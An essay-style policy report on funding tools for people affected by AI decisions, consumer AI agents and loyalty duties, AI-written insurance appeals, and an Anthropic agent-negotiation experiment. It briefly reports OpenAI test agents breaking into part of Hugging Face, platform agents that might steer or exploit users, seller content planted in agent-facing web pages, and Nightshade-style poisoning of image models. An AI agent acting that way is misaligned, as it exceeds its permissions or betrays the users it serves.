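Suppose a nonprofit wants to ask every leasing chatbot in a state about housing vouchers each week and report the ones that refuse them. The program would cost $500,000 a year. If 50,000 households are looking for a home with a voucher, and the program saves each of them $25 in wasted application fees, the total benefit is $1.25 million.

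No household would pay more than $25, and most have good reason to pay nothing, because a landlord who corrects a chatbot corrects it for everyone. Economists would call the correction a public good, because non-payers can't be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. If one household in twenty paid $10, the nonprofit would collect $25,000, but finding those households might cost more. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Similarly, it is much easier to sell to a few hundred property managers than to 50,000 voucher holders.

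Many of the households are also poor. Someone with $40 left at the end of the month may not spend $25 even on something worth more than that to them.

Some tools for affected people are easier to sell. An app that checks whether a renter's screening report lists someone else's eviction helps mainly that renter, and the seller can turn away people who don't pay. Investors might back the app, or a donor might pay for its first few years, whereas the chatbot-testing program would need a donor every year.

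### Paying for software or for people

Someone still has to act on the errors a tool finds. For example, a legal aid office with three lawyers who each spend 1,500 hours a year on screening errors, at ten hours a case, would handle 450 cases a year. A fourth lawyer would cost $100,000 a year, and software that cuts the time per case to six hours would cost $150,000.

| The office pays for | Extra cost | Cases a year | Cost per extra case |
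|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 450 | – |
| Fourth lawyer | $100,000 | 600 | $667 |
| Software | $150,000 | 750 | $500 |
| Both | $250,000 | 1,000 | $455 |

The figures are invented, but they show why a donor might pay for both the software and a fourth lawyer, who adds 150 cases without the software and 250 with it. If the software saved only one hour per case, it would add 50 cases at a cost of $3,000 each, and the donor should hire the lawyer instead. Funders rarely publish measurements of the time saved, so they are mostly guessing whether the software or the lawyer is the better buy.

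Many grants pay for people rather than software. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is funding coverage of AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *Four programmes to shape AI* describes grants of up to €60,000 for consumer, human rights and technology-justice groups, partly to ensure that technical standards respect fundamental rights. Neither programme builds software for rejected applicants, though journalists exposed the Dutch student-grant algorithm and UnitedHealth's care predictions.

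### What funders have promised and paid

The Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, made an early attempt to fund tools for outside auditors. In 2022 it backed a project led by Deb Raji to find out what these auditors needed and then help build it. In the project's glossary, internal auditors aim to minimise liability, while external auditors seek changes that reduce harm to the people they represent. The first phase was a survey of existing tools, and the project's best-known product is the inventory of 390 tools. Later phases were to include audit challenges or new products.

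Two larger programmes came from the same group of people. At the 2024 San Francisco meeting, Camille François and colleagues focused on the needs of developers, whom they saw as the people who ultimately put safety practices to work. François later launched ROOST, which gives away safety software, and her co-author Ayah Bdeir now runs Current AI, which aims to build a free public alternative to commercial AI. Both organisations started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

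*Launching ROOST*, by François, puts ROOST's initial funding at $28 million. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* puts it at $27 million and lists Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox among the funders. According to *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025), the first year's releases included Osprey, a tool donated by Discord for investigating abuse on a platform, and Coop, which helps moderators review content and report child sexual abuse material. ROOST also worked with OpenAI to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies a policy written by whoever runs it.

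Current AI had more than $400 million in commitments by July 2026, including €100 million from the French government, but had only just started spending (Stanciuc, 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*). The commitments cover about a sixth of the five-year target of $2.5 billion given in the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*. Stanciuc gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and wants to look it up in her own language. A tool for this would help people whom commercial AI serves badly, but it would not help someone contest a decision.

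Ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years through Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Their pooled fund awarded its first $8 million in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 each, mostly for policy research, advocacy, journalism and education, and $3 million for a project that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million.

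The biggest pledge comes closest to paying for tools that individuals would use. NextLadder Ventures (2026) plans to spend $1 billion over seven years on software that helps Americans manage their finances, find work and claim benefits. It is still "exploring" housing and legal aid. The money comes from the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other philanthropies. Anthropic adds credits for its Claude models and expert support worth $1.5 million a year, according to TechRadar's *A new Bill Gates charity foundation is spending $1bn*. That is about 1% of NextLadder's planned average annual spending.

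OpenAI's charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, has paid out faster. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports on a first $50 million, most of it in grants to 208 community groups. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces another $50 million for 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. Two of them work directly with people in disputes. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance in California is piloting AI for client intake and multilingual material, and JustFix in New York is exploring AI that helps renters understand rent records and deal with eviction.

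The Legal Services Corporation has run a smaller programme for much longer. Since 2000 it has used money from Congress to give legal aid groups technology grants, recently worth about $5 million a year, for things such as self-help websites and software that fills in court forms.

Governments also fund AI safety research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million programme on making AI systems do what people intend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that its fund has given more than $5 million to 11 recipients for work such as monitoring AI agents and detecting biological threats. If it succeeds, this research could protect everyone a little, but a rejected tenant cannot use it to challenge a score.

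In the table, † marks a company that builds or sells AI, or its foundation.

| Programme | Promised | Known to be awarded | Main sources of money | What affected people receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla audit tooling | Not stated | Not stated | Mozilla, which earns most of its income from a search deal with Google† | A public list of audit tools |
| ROOST | $27–28 million | Not stated | Google†, OpenAI†, Discord, Roblox and others | Protection on platforms that adopt the software |
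| Current AI | Over $400 million | Spending had just begun in July 2026 | France, foundations, Google DeepMind†, Salesforce† | Public datasets and AI, if the plans succeed |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | $8 million from the pooled fund | Ten foundations | Advocacy, reporting and public meetings |
| NextLadder Ventures | Over $1 billion | Not stated | Philanthropies; credits and support from Anthropic† | Tools for benefits, jobs and money |
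| People-First AI Fund | $100 million | $100 million | OpenAI Foundation† | Help from local nonprofits |
| Legal Services Corporation technology grants | About $5 million a year | About $5 million a year | US Congress | Legal websites, forms and faster legal aid |
| UK alignment research | £27 million | 60 projects | UK government and partners, including Anthropic† | Nothing directly |
| AI Safety Fund | Not stated | Over $5 million in one round | AI companies† and philanthropies | Nothing directly |

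The pledges in this table total more than $2 billion, but hardly any of the awards pay for software that shows why an AI system rejected someone or helps that person get the decision changed. The closest examples are the two legal-help groups in the OpenAI Foundation's list, and the foundation describes both as still piloting or exploring their tools.

### Three tools after launch

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded, released it in 2020, and a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, and editors check it and group it with other reports of the same event. The database has more than 1,000 incidents, and researchers and journalists use it to look for patterns.

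A database like this needs constant upkeep because a person has to read and classify each new incident. Like court records, it contains few ordinary rejections. No published study appears to show that it has reduced any type of harm, and such a study would be hard to design.

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which won the home-care case, created the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub with two other nonprofits, Upturn and the National Health Law Program. The hub gives advocates case studies and advice on fighting benefit cuts made by software. A lawyer elsewhere can learn which records the Arkansas team requested and which legal arguments worked.

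The Hub costs little to copy, but using it is expensive because each dispute still needs a lawyer or an organiser. Nobody seems to have counted how many people kept their benefits because an advocate read it. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the Arkansas case, has since founded TechTonic Justice, a nonprofit that fights AI harms to low-income people. A donor who wanted more victories like the one in Arkansas could fund more lawyers with experience of such cases, as well as the website.

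Glaze and Nightshade are rare examples of widely used tools for affected people. Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in 2024, and offers both for free. Glaze makes small changes to an artist's image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade is meant to damage the model itself, for instance by teaching it that a picture of a dog shows a cat. MIT Technology Review reported that about 7.5 million people had downloaded the tools by July 2025.

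Research grants helped pay for the work on Glaze. Its developers run a free web version for artists who lack a powerful computer, and they must pay for cloud servers for as long as people use it.

The tools have measured effects, at least in the laboratory. Zhao's group reported in 2023 that Glaze disrupted style copying more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time when someone tried to defeat it. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues found that simple methods, such as enlarging an image with other software, could bypass Glaze and similar protections. In 2025 another team built LightShed, which recognised images treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time and could remove much of the protection.

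Artists cannot apply software updates from Zhao's group to pictures that AI companies have already copied. The tools may still be worth using if they make copying more expensive, but download counts cannot show whether they do. A one-off grant is a poor fit for a defence that other researchers keep breaking.

### Donors' priorities and companies' money

Donors, not affected people, decide what to fund. Humanity AI's new $10 million is for education, labour and the economy, and the arts. A group of job applicants might qualify, but a tenants' group contesting tenant-screening scores would have to present housing as an economic issue. A donor close to the AI safety movement may care more about runaway AI than about faulty screening scores.

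In its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), Humanity AI asks for projects in which the people most affected set the goals and drive the work, though the foundations still choose the topics and the winners. The OpenAI Foundation's grants leave more decisions to recipients, because they are unrestricted and don't require anyone to use OpenAI's products.

Donors can also shape a tool by asking its makers to earn income from it. One of NextLadder's partners, the DRK Foundation, offers organisations $300,000 each. Its call for applications, *The DRK + NLV Navigation Technology Initiative*, lists eviction prevention as a possible use. Most winners will already have $600,000 to $3 million in yearly revenue or committed funding, and at least one paying or contracted customer. Poor tenants are unlikely to be that customer, but a city agency, a health insurer or a landlord might be, and the makers would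 then have to satisfy that customer. The condition is reasonable for an app that helps people enrol in benefits, because earned income makes a tool less dependent on grants. But it would rule out the chatbot-testing program, which has nothing to sell to the people it checks.

A group funded by an AI company may hesitate to criticise it, which matters more when the group's work calls for such criticism. A tenants' group with an OpenAI grant mostly opposes landlords, so its conflict of interest is small unless a landlord's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. A group that investigates OpenAI itself would have much more reason to hold back, particularly if it hoped for another grant. Having several funders reduces this risk, and so does a grant that the funder cannot cut off halfway.

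Charities without a formal link to an AI company can still depend on the industry's success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Stan estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock-market listings. Donors who hold shares in AI companies have more to give when those companies do well, which could make them reluctant to fund work that lowers the share price. Redwood's investigation suggests that they are not always reluctant.

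### Pledges that lapse and free tools that firms adopt

A large pledge can take years to become grants. Humanity AI is more than a year into a five-year programme, and the $8 million it has awarded from its pooled fund is 1.6% of the total pledge. The real share is probably higher, since the member foundations also make their own grants, and new programmes usually start slowly. NextLadder, however, has shortened its schedule. In July 2025, the Ballmer Group's *National Philanthropies Join Forces to Advance Economic Mobility and Access to Opportunity* set out a 15-year spending period for the fund, which now plans to spend the money in seven. Tools would get more money sooner, but they would need another source of income by about 2033.

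Smaller groups are the first affected when donors' interests change. The African digital-rights organisation CIPESA received a record 430 applications for its latest round of funding and made 18 grants, totalling $320,000. It linked the number of applications to the changing funding landscape. Public funding can also lapse, and funding for the Legal Services Corporation is under threat.

Even a tool that donors continue to fund may be used mainly by firms, because open-source licences normally let anyone use the software and companies have more engineers to install it than tenants' groups do. ROOST was built for online platforms from the start. Its users include small platforms, as ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* describes, which might otherwise have to buy expensive commercial products. If a platform uses the software to find child abuse material, children benefit without using the software themselves.

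A fair-housing group like Open Communities could also use a company's tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, to search thousands of saved chatbot replies for refusals to take vouchers. The group would write a policy that defines such a refusal, and a lawyer would read only the replies the model flags. The group would have to check how many refusals the model missed, and somebody would have to pay the lawyer. A donor who wants to be sure that firms don't capture the benefit can fund software that firms have little use for, such as a program that drafts disputes to screening companies.

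### Levies, leftover settlements and public contracts

A levy would require deployers or AI vendors to pay. Britain already has one for gambling companies. They used to make voluntary donations for research and treatment, which led critics to question the independence of the charities that took the money. Since April 2025 the companies have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their takings, which the government expected to raise about £100 million a year for treatment, prevention and research.

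A levy on tenant screening could be simple to collect. If landlords bought 10 million reports a year, 50 cents on each would raise $5 million, about as much as the Legal Services Corporation's technology grants. Charging the screening company per report would avoid New York's problem of employers deciding for themselves that a law does not cover them. However, landlords often charge applicants for screening, so applicants might pay the 50 cents. They could still benefit if the money paid for something none of them could buy alone. Pooled audit fees are similar but pay only for the audits.

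Unclaimed settlement money already reaches some legal aid groups. When money is left over from a class action, an American court can give it to a charity whose work is close to the purpose of the case, a practice called *cy pres*. Illinois law requires at least half of such leftovers to go to legal aid. The sums are irregular. If a tenth of a settlement the size of SafeRent's went unclaimed, it would pay for the fourth lawyer in the earlier example for a little over two years. The money also depends on somebody having sued successfully, so there will be least of it for harms that nobody notices.

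A defendant may try to influence where settlement money goes. Facebook settled a privacy case over its Beacon advertising program for $9.5 million, and about $6.5 million of that was used to create a new foundation with a Facebook executive on its board. Courts can avoid this by choosing an existing charity with no ties to either side.

Public procurement uses money that governments already spend. A state that pays $20 million a year for software to assess benefit claims could set aside 1%, or $200,000, for testers chosen by legal aid groups. In Arkansas, testers might have entered the answers of an invented person with cerebral palsy and noticed that the system assigned the wrong number of care hours before hundreds of people lost care. The contract could also require the vendor to keep records that claimants can see. The agency would be paying for criticism of its own system, so legislators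 would need to protect the money from cuts after an embarrassing result.

Private landlords and employers don't buy through public contracts. Housing authorities have some influence over landlords who accept vouchers because they pay most of the rent, and they could ask those landlords to use only screening companies that allow independent testing. But if the condition were too burdensome, landlords might stop accepting vouchers where the law lets them.

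## Proposals for AI agents that act for consumers

Organisations run most donor-funded tools on behalf of many people. Some researchers and legislators would rather give each person an AI agent that can read a contract, dispute a charge or argue with an insurer for them.

Some early consumer software only gave warnings. In 2019 researchers in Italy published CLAUDETTE, a program that flags potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service. Trained on 50 contracts, it found about 80% of the clauses that legal experts had marked. A consumer who saw the warning still had to accept the contract or go without the service. Other services acted for the user. DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer" company, started in 2015 with appeals against parking fines, and in 2022 it showed a chatbot negotiating $120 a year off an internet bill. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison,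 Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that models have improved so much since then that whether websites will let agents in is now a bigger question than whether the agents are capable enough.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect most early AI agents to work more like a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between two people and may profit from both, than like a lawyer, who represents one client. They call an agent that serves the company controlling it a "platform agent", and one that serves only its user an "agent advocate".

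Suppose a renter asks an AI agent for a two-bedroom apartment under $1,500 a month. A platform agent run by a listings site might rank the landlords who buy the most advertising first. It could also use what it knows about the renter, such as when their lease ends, to estimate how much the renter would pay if rushed. An agent advocate would search several sites and rank the results by what the renter asked for, without disclosing the lease date.

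Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents will win by default. Large internet companies already have the users and their data, need a return on what they have spent on AI, and can buy or obstruct smaller rivals. An agent that has learned someone's habits over several years is also hard to leave. To change the outcome, they propose three conditions:

1. **Public access to computing power and capable models.** A small company that builds its agent on a platform's model depends on that platform's permission. Models that anyone can download and run remove this dependence, but the best ones need more computing power than most people own, so governments would have to help provide it.
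2. **Open standards for interoperability and safety.** Agents would carry credentials that identify who is responsible for them, and use shared protocols to communicate. Clearinghouses, much like the systems behind card payments, would check transactions for fraud and for collusion between agents.
3. **Market regulation.** Regulators would stop platforms from blocking outside agents, and might require them to provide a technical connection for authorised ones.

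Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has a weakness, because companies that sell agent advocates face the same profit pressure that leads platforms to build self-serving agents. A company could start out loyal to its users and change course once it had enough of them. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have also often failed. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents have an advantage over those attempts, because one agent can work across several existing services and doesn't need everyone to move to a new one.

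### Loyalty as a term in a contract

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit best known for testing products, is working with Stanford University on a project called Loyal Agents. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, the project is developing ratings of how loyal and capable agents are, a way for people to move their personal context between AI systems, and a method for granting and revoking an agent's permission to act.

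Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* would require the organisation that runs an AI agent to put the consumer first and refuse hidden payments from sellers. Because software cannot agree to take on legal duties, the paper places them on an "agentic system", meaning the agent together with that organisation.

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report that the Stanford side commissioned, suggests how to make the duty of loyalty binding. Courts have not settled whether an AI company owes its users the loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, so Greenwood would avoid the question by writing specific promises into the company's contract. A second document would record what the user has authorised, such as a spending limit and approved sellers.

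Greenwood gives the example of an agent that earns a 3% commission on certain televisions. When asked for a 55-inch set under $800, the agent can recommend the best one on the merits and disclose the commission, or it can leave out the sets that earn it a commission and explain why. Anyone who reads the agent's answer can check whether it did either, while a promise to "act in good faith" would be much harder to check. Greenwood also built tests for such promises.

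Consumers would still have to enforce the contract, and its terms may require arbitration. If the agent steers someone to a television that costs $50 too much, the loss is far too small to justify a lawsuit. Greenwood's approach would therefore work best if a regulator or a rating service checked many transactions at once.

In April 2026, Greenwood also surveyed the consumer terms of four leading AI products: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies neither expressly accepted nor expressly denied a duty of loyalty in those terms, but they placed most of the risk on users through warnings about accuracy, disclaimers and limits on liability. Paying for a subscription made no real difference.

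Anthropic caps its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and loses $2,000 through an agent's mistake could recover at most $120. Google's cap is the greater of $200 or twelve months' fees, which would be $240 for the same subscriber. Courts may not enforce these limits in every case.

Companies that sell software to law firms often accept a limited agency role that consumer AI companies avoid. They follow the firm's instructions, keep its data confidential and don't use the data for unrelated purposes. They agree to this because law firms want software that fits the rule in *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision. Under that rule, a client's communications can stay privileged when an outsider sees them, if the outsider is acting as the lawyer's agent and is needed for the legal advice.

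Greenwood concludes that sellers choose the terms consumers get for market reasons, not because the technology requires them. But a law firm can refuse to buy software that puts its clients' secrets at risk, and it spends enough to be worth accommodating. An individual with a $20 subscription has to take the standard terms. Sellers can therefore accept duties to protect customers, but they seem to do so for customers with bargaining power.

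### Appeals against health insurers

American patients already use AI to contest their insurers' refusals. Counterforce Health, in North Carolina, offers free software that reads a patient's denial letter and insurance policy, then drafts an appeal, according to POZ's *AI vs. AI*. The charity Triage Cancer offers a free tool built on the same system, described in its *Triage Health Appeals Navigator*. The company Sheer Health answers questions about bills for free but charges patients to handle a dispute.

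A patient named Reisen, whose insurer had twice refused to cover a medicine, won her third appeal with an 11-page letter from Counterforce, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). A single success cannot show whether the letter made the difference. The available success rates are hard to compare:

| Appeals | Success rate | Where the figure comes from |
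|---|---|---|
| Denied claims, federal marketplace insurance, 2024 | 34% | KFF, a health-policy research group |
| Refusals to approve care in advance, marketplace insurance, 2025 | 43% | KFF |
| Appeals written with Counterforce | Over 50% | Company figure |
| Appeals written with Counterforce | 70% | Company figure |

KFF's numbers appear in Likelier's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* and employercoverage's *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026). The lower company figure comes from GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), and the higher one from CareYaya's *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*. Counterforce's co-founder also helped start CareYaya.

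The company figures could be accurate even if the letters made no difference. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives appeal success rates of about 35% for marketplace plans and over 80% for Medicare Advantage. If half of Counterforce's users had marketplace plans and half had Medicare Advantage, about 57% would win at those rates. People who look for an appeals service may also have stronger cases than those who don't.

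Such services might help more by getting more people to appeal than by writing better letters. Patients appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied marketplace claims in 2024. If better letters raised the success rate from 34% to 50%, about 42,000 more appeals would succeed. Doubling the number of appeals at the old rate would add about 89,000 successful ones, although the extra appeals might be weaker. There may be less room for growth than these figures suggest, because insurers count every rejected claim, and many are probably trivial. In a survey that Unell cites, about half of the people who reported a denial in their family had appealed.

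No independent study appears to have compared the outcomes of appeals written with and without AI. Researchers have instead examined the quality of the models' work. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT draft requests for kidney medicines in 29 scenarios. They judged whether the letters were correct and well argued, not whether insurers approved them.

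*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* describes a test of six models on South Korea's insurance rules for cancer drugs. The models were right in 78% to 89% of cases. They did worst on cases the rules left undecidable, recognising only 45% to 70% of them. A patient with such a case might get a confident letter when they actually need another document from their doctor.

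Patients can often get that kind of evidence from the insurer. Most Americans who are denied coverage have a right to their claim file, which can include case notes and recorded phone calls. ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* is a free tool that generates the request.

### Can a company serve users and shareholders?

The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed an earlier version of the loyal agent, in which online platforms would become "information fiduciaries" and owe their users duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that a company such as Facebook could not be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Its directors already owe duties to the shareholders, who profit when users spend more time on the site and reveal more about themselves.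 Khan and Pozen also feared that the proposal would distract from stronger measures, such as breaking up the largest companies.

Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would take priority. This resolves the formal conflict between duties to shareholders and users, but the company would still profit from interpreting its duty to users as narrowly as it could.

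How closely the interests of an AI agent's maker match the user's depends on who pays for the agent. Suppose someone pays $240 a year for an agent and spends $10,000 a year through it. A 3% commission from sellers would bring the maker another $300, more than the subscription. If the maker earns only the subscription, its interests are much closer to the user's. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it may still want commissions to cover its costs.

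Legislation could forbid the worst conflicts of interest. A draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would prohibit an agent from benefiting at its user's expense or using the user's data for advertising. Users could not waive these protections, and regulators would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Warner introduced the bill in July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it went to the Senate's commerce committee.

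The law would be hard to enforce. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent made a choice. An agent that misjudges what a user wanted may look the same as one that favours a seller. Goodman also doubts that the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the law, is still independent enough, now that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss its commissioners.

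The draft would let outside bodies certify agents as loyal. It would bar any single agent company or platform from supplying most of a certifier's revenue, but several together could supply all of it. A certifier might then compete for clients by being lenient, as auditors hired by polluters did in Gujarat.

Sellers may also try to influence an agent whose maker is honest. Last month Time published *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026). The version of the page for AI agents contains a long advertisement for the Project Management Institute, including an answer to whether its certificate is worth having. The advertisement is harmless and labelled as sponsored, but a patient who sends an agent to read the article would probably never know it was there.

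### Websites that keep agents out

An agent can't compare prices or cancel a subscription if the website blocks it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser has an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's systems. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to protect its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

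An appeals court overturned the order in August. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the browser runs on the customer's own computer, so the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, and that Perplexity had probably not broken the anti-hacking laws. MediaPost (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* that the court left that ruling in place in September. But Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, and the court's reasoning may not protect an agent that visits the site from its maker's servers.

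Websites have some good reasons to restrict agents. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate twenty times as much traffic as a person. Agents can also be dangerous. In July OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had broken into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Pattison, Kolt, Lazar and colleagues propose that people should normally be able to use an agent wherever they could act themselves. The agent would have to identify itself, and the website could restrict it only as much as needed to address a concrete risk. They doubt that protecting advertising income is a good enough reason to restrict agents, since people are already allowed to use ad blockers. Publishers that depend on advertising would need another source of income, and the researchers suggest that agents could make small payments for what they read.

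Warner's draft would similarly require platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to give registered agents access on fair terms. The platforms could still set security standards and shut out agents that repeatedly help with fraud.

### Better agents for people with more money

Greenwood suggests that companies could sell contractual loyalty as a premium service. People who can't afford it would then have weaker agents, and might end up worse off. Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month, and 20 of them buy an agent for $50 a month that negotiates $75 off the rent. Those 20 tenants each save $25 a month after paying for the agent. If the landlord can recover the lost $1,500 from the other 80 tenants, each of them pays $18.75 more a month.

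As a partial remedy, Kapoor and colleagues suggest public models and computing power to narrow the gap in ability between agents. They also suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability. That may work when one person sells furniture to another, but a tenant cannot insist that the landlord use a weaker model.

Wealthy people already have lawyers, brokers and assistants, and Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could bring some of that help to everyone else. The free insurance appeals are an example, though they depend on someone paying for the service.

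### A bill and a rejection

Suppose an internet provider raises a customer's price from $60 to $80 a month. The customer's agent finds a rival that charges $55, checks the contract for an exit fee and asks the provider to match the offer. The provider would lose $960 a year if the customer left, so it has a reason to bargain.

The same person then applies for a job and receives an email saying that the employer has chosen other candidates. The email doesn't mention that a screening program put the application below the cut-off. In most of the United States, a private employer doesn't have to explain the decision or hear an appeal, and it has plenty of other applicants. It can ignore even an excellent letter from the agent asking for reconsideration.

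An agent is equally capable whether it acts for a customer or a rejected applicant, but the customer can leave, while the applicant has nothing to withhold. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents should have access because they only exercise rights their users already have. Warner's draft similarly gives an agent no more access to a platform than its user has.

| Situation in the US | What the person already has | What an agent could do |
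|---|---|---|
| A higher internet bill | A contract and, usually, another provider | Negotiate or switch |
| A refused health-insurance claim | Reasons, a claim file and a right of appeal | Gather the evidence and write the appeal |
| A rental rejection based on a screening report | Notice of the report and a right to dispute errors in it | Get a stranger's eviction removed, but not challenge how the score weighs accurate records |
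| A job rejection based on an undisclosed score | Discrimination law, if the applicant suspects a violation | Very little |

An agent could still help the job applicant by sending out more applications. That works if employers judge applicants differently, but if they all buy the same screening program, it will repeat its mistake at each employer.

Proposals for consumer agents therefore help existing customers most, unless the law gives other affected people rights that an agent can use. European data protection law provides some such rights. For example, someone rejected for a job or a loan by software alone can generally ask for a person to review the decision. Few applicants are likely to know about this right, but an agent could recognise when it applies and write the request in seconds.

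## Experiments on AI agents that negotiate for people

An AI agent disputing an internet bill for a customer could waste the customer's bargaining power in two ways. It could bargain badly, or it could bargain hard but break the customer's instructions, for example by revealing private information. Researchers have looked for both problems in simulations and in studies with volunteers, but no published trial appears to have randomly assigned AI agents to people for disputes with real companies.

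### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for used goods that the company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting anyone. Each person had $100 to spend, and people later handed over the real goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

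The researchers ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants learned which one only after answering a survey about all four.

The table shows what changed when someone had the stronger model. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 5%.

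| Outcome | Difference with the stronger model | Probability if the model had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 38% |

These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In the market that counted, agents made 186 deals, so the average person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At that rate, the weaker model would have cost someone about $14, plus whatever they lost by making fewer deals. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

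Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the price estimates. Models were assigned to people at random, but the completed deals were not a random sample. If Opus agents were better at finding promising trades, the estimates may overstate how much better they haggled.

People with the weaker model seemed not to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as balanced. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. But opposite complaints can cancel out in an average on this scale. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, someone who overpaid for a lamp and undersold a bike might answer 2 and 6, which averages 4.

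The survey also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference. These people saw all their results side by side, whereas a customer normally sees one deal and can't know what a better agent would have got.

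### Why an insurer is harder to bargain with than a colleague

The volunteers shared an office, so they had reasons to be nice to each other. One asked Claude not to come across as a haggler. An insurer would not have that concern, and its agent would always represent the company, with the company's records and a contract that the company wrote. Most volunteers could also go without whatever they were haggling over, whereas a tenant who rejects a rent increase may have to move.

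In the experiment, who got the better model was random, but in practice companies can choose and tune their models. If a retailer spent $20,000 tuning its refund agent and saved $3 per negotiation, it would recover the money after about 6,700 negotiations, which a large retailer might have in a week. No individual customer will ever have that many, so tuning is another advantage of being a repeat player.

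Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially adversarial, and that companies might try to manipulate agents or trick them into revealing information. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits from a finding that the better one pays for itself. Random assignment makes the finding more believable than an ordinary sales claim.

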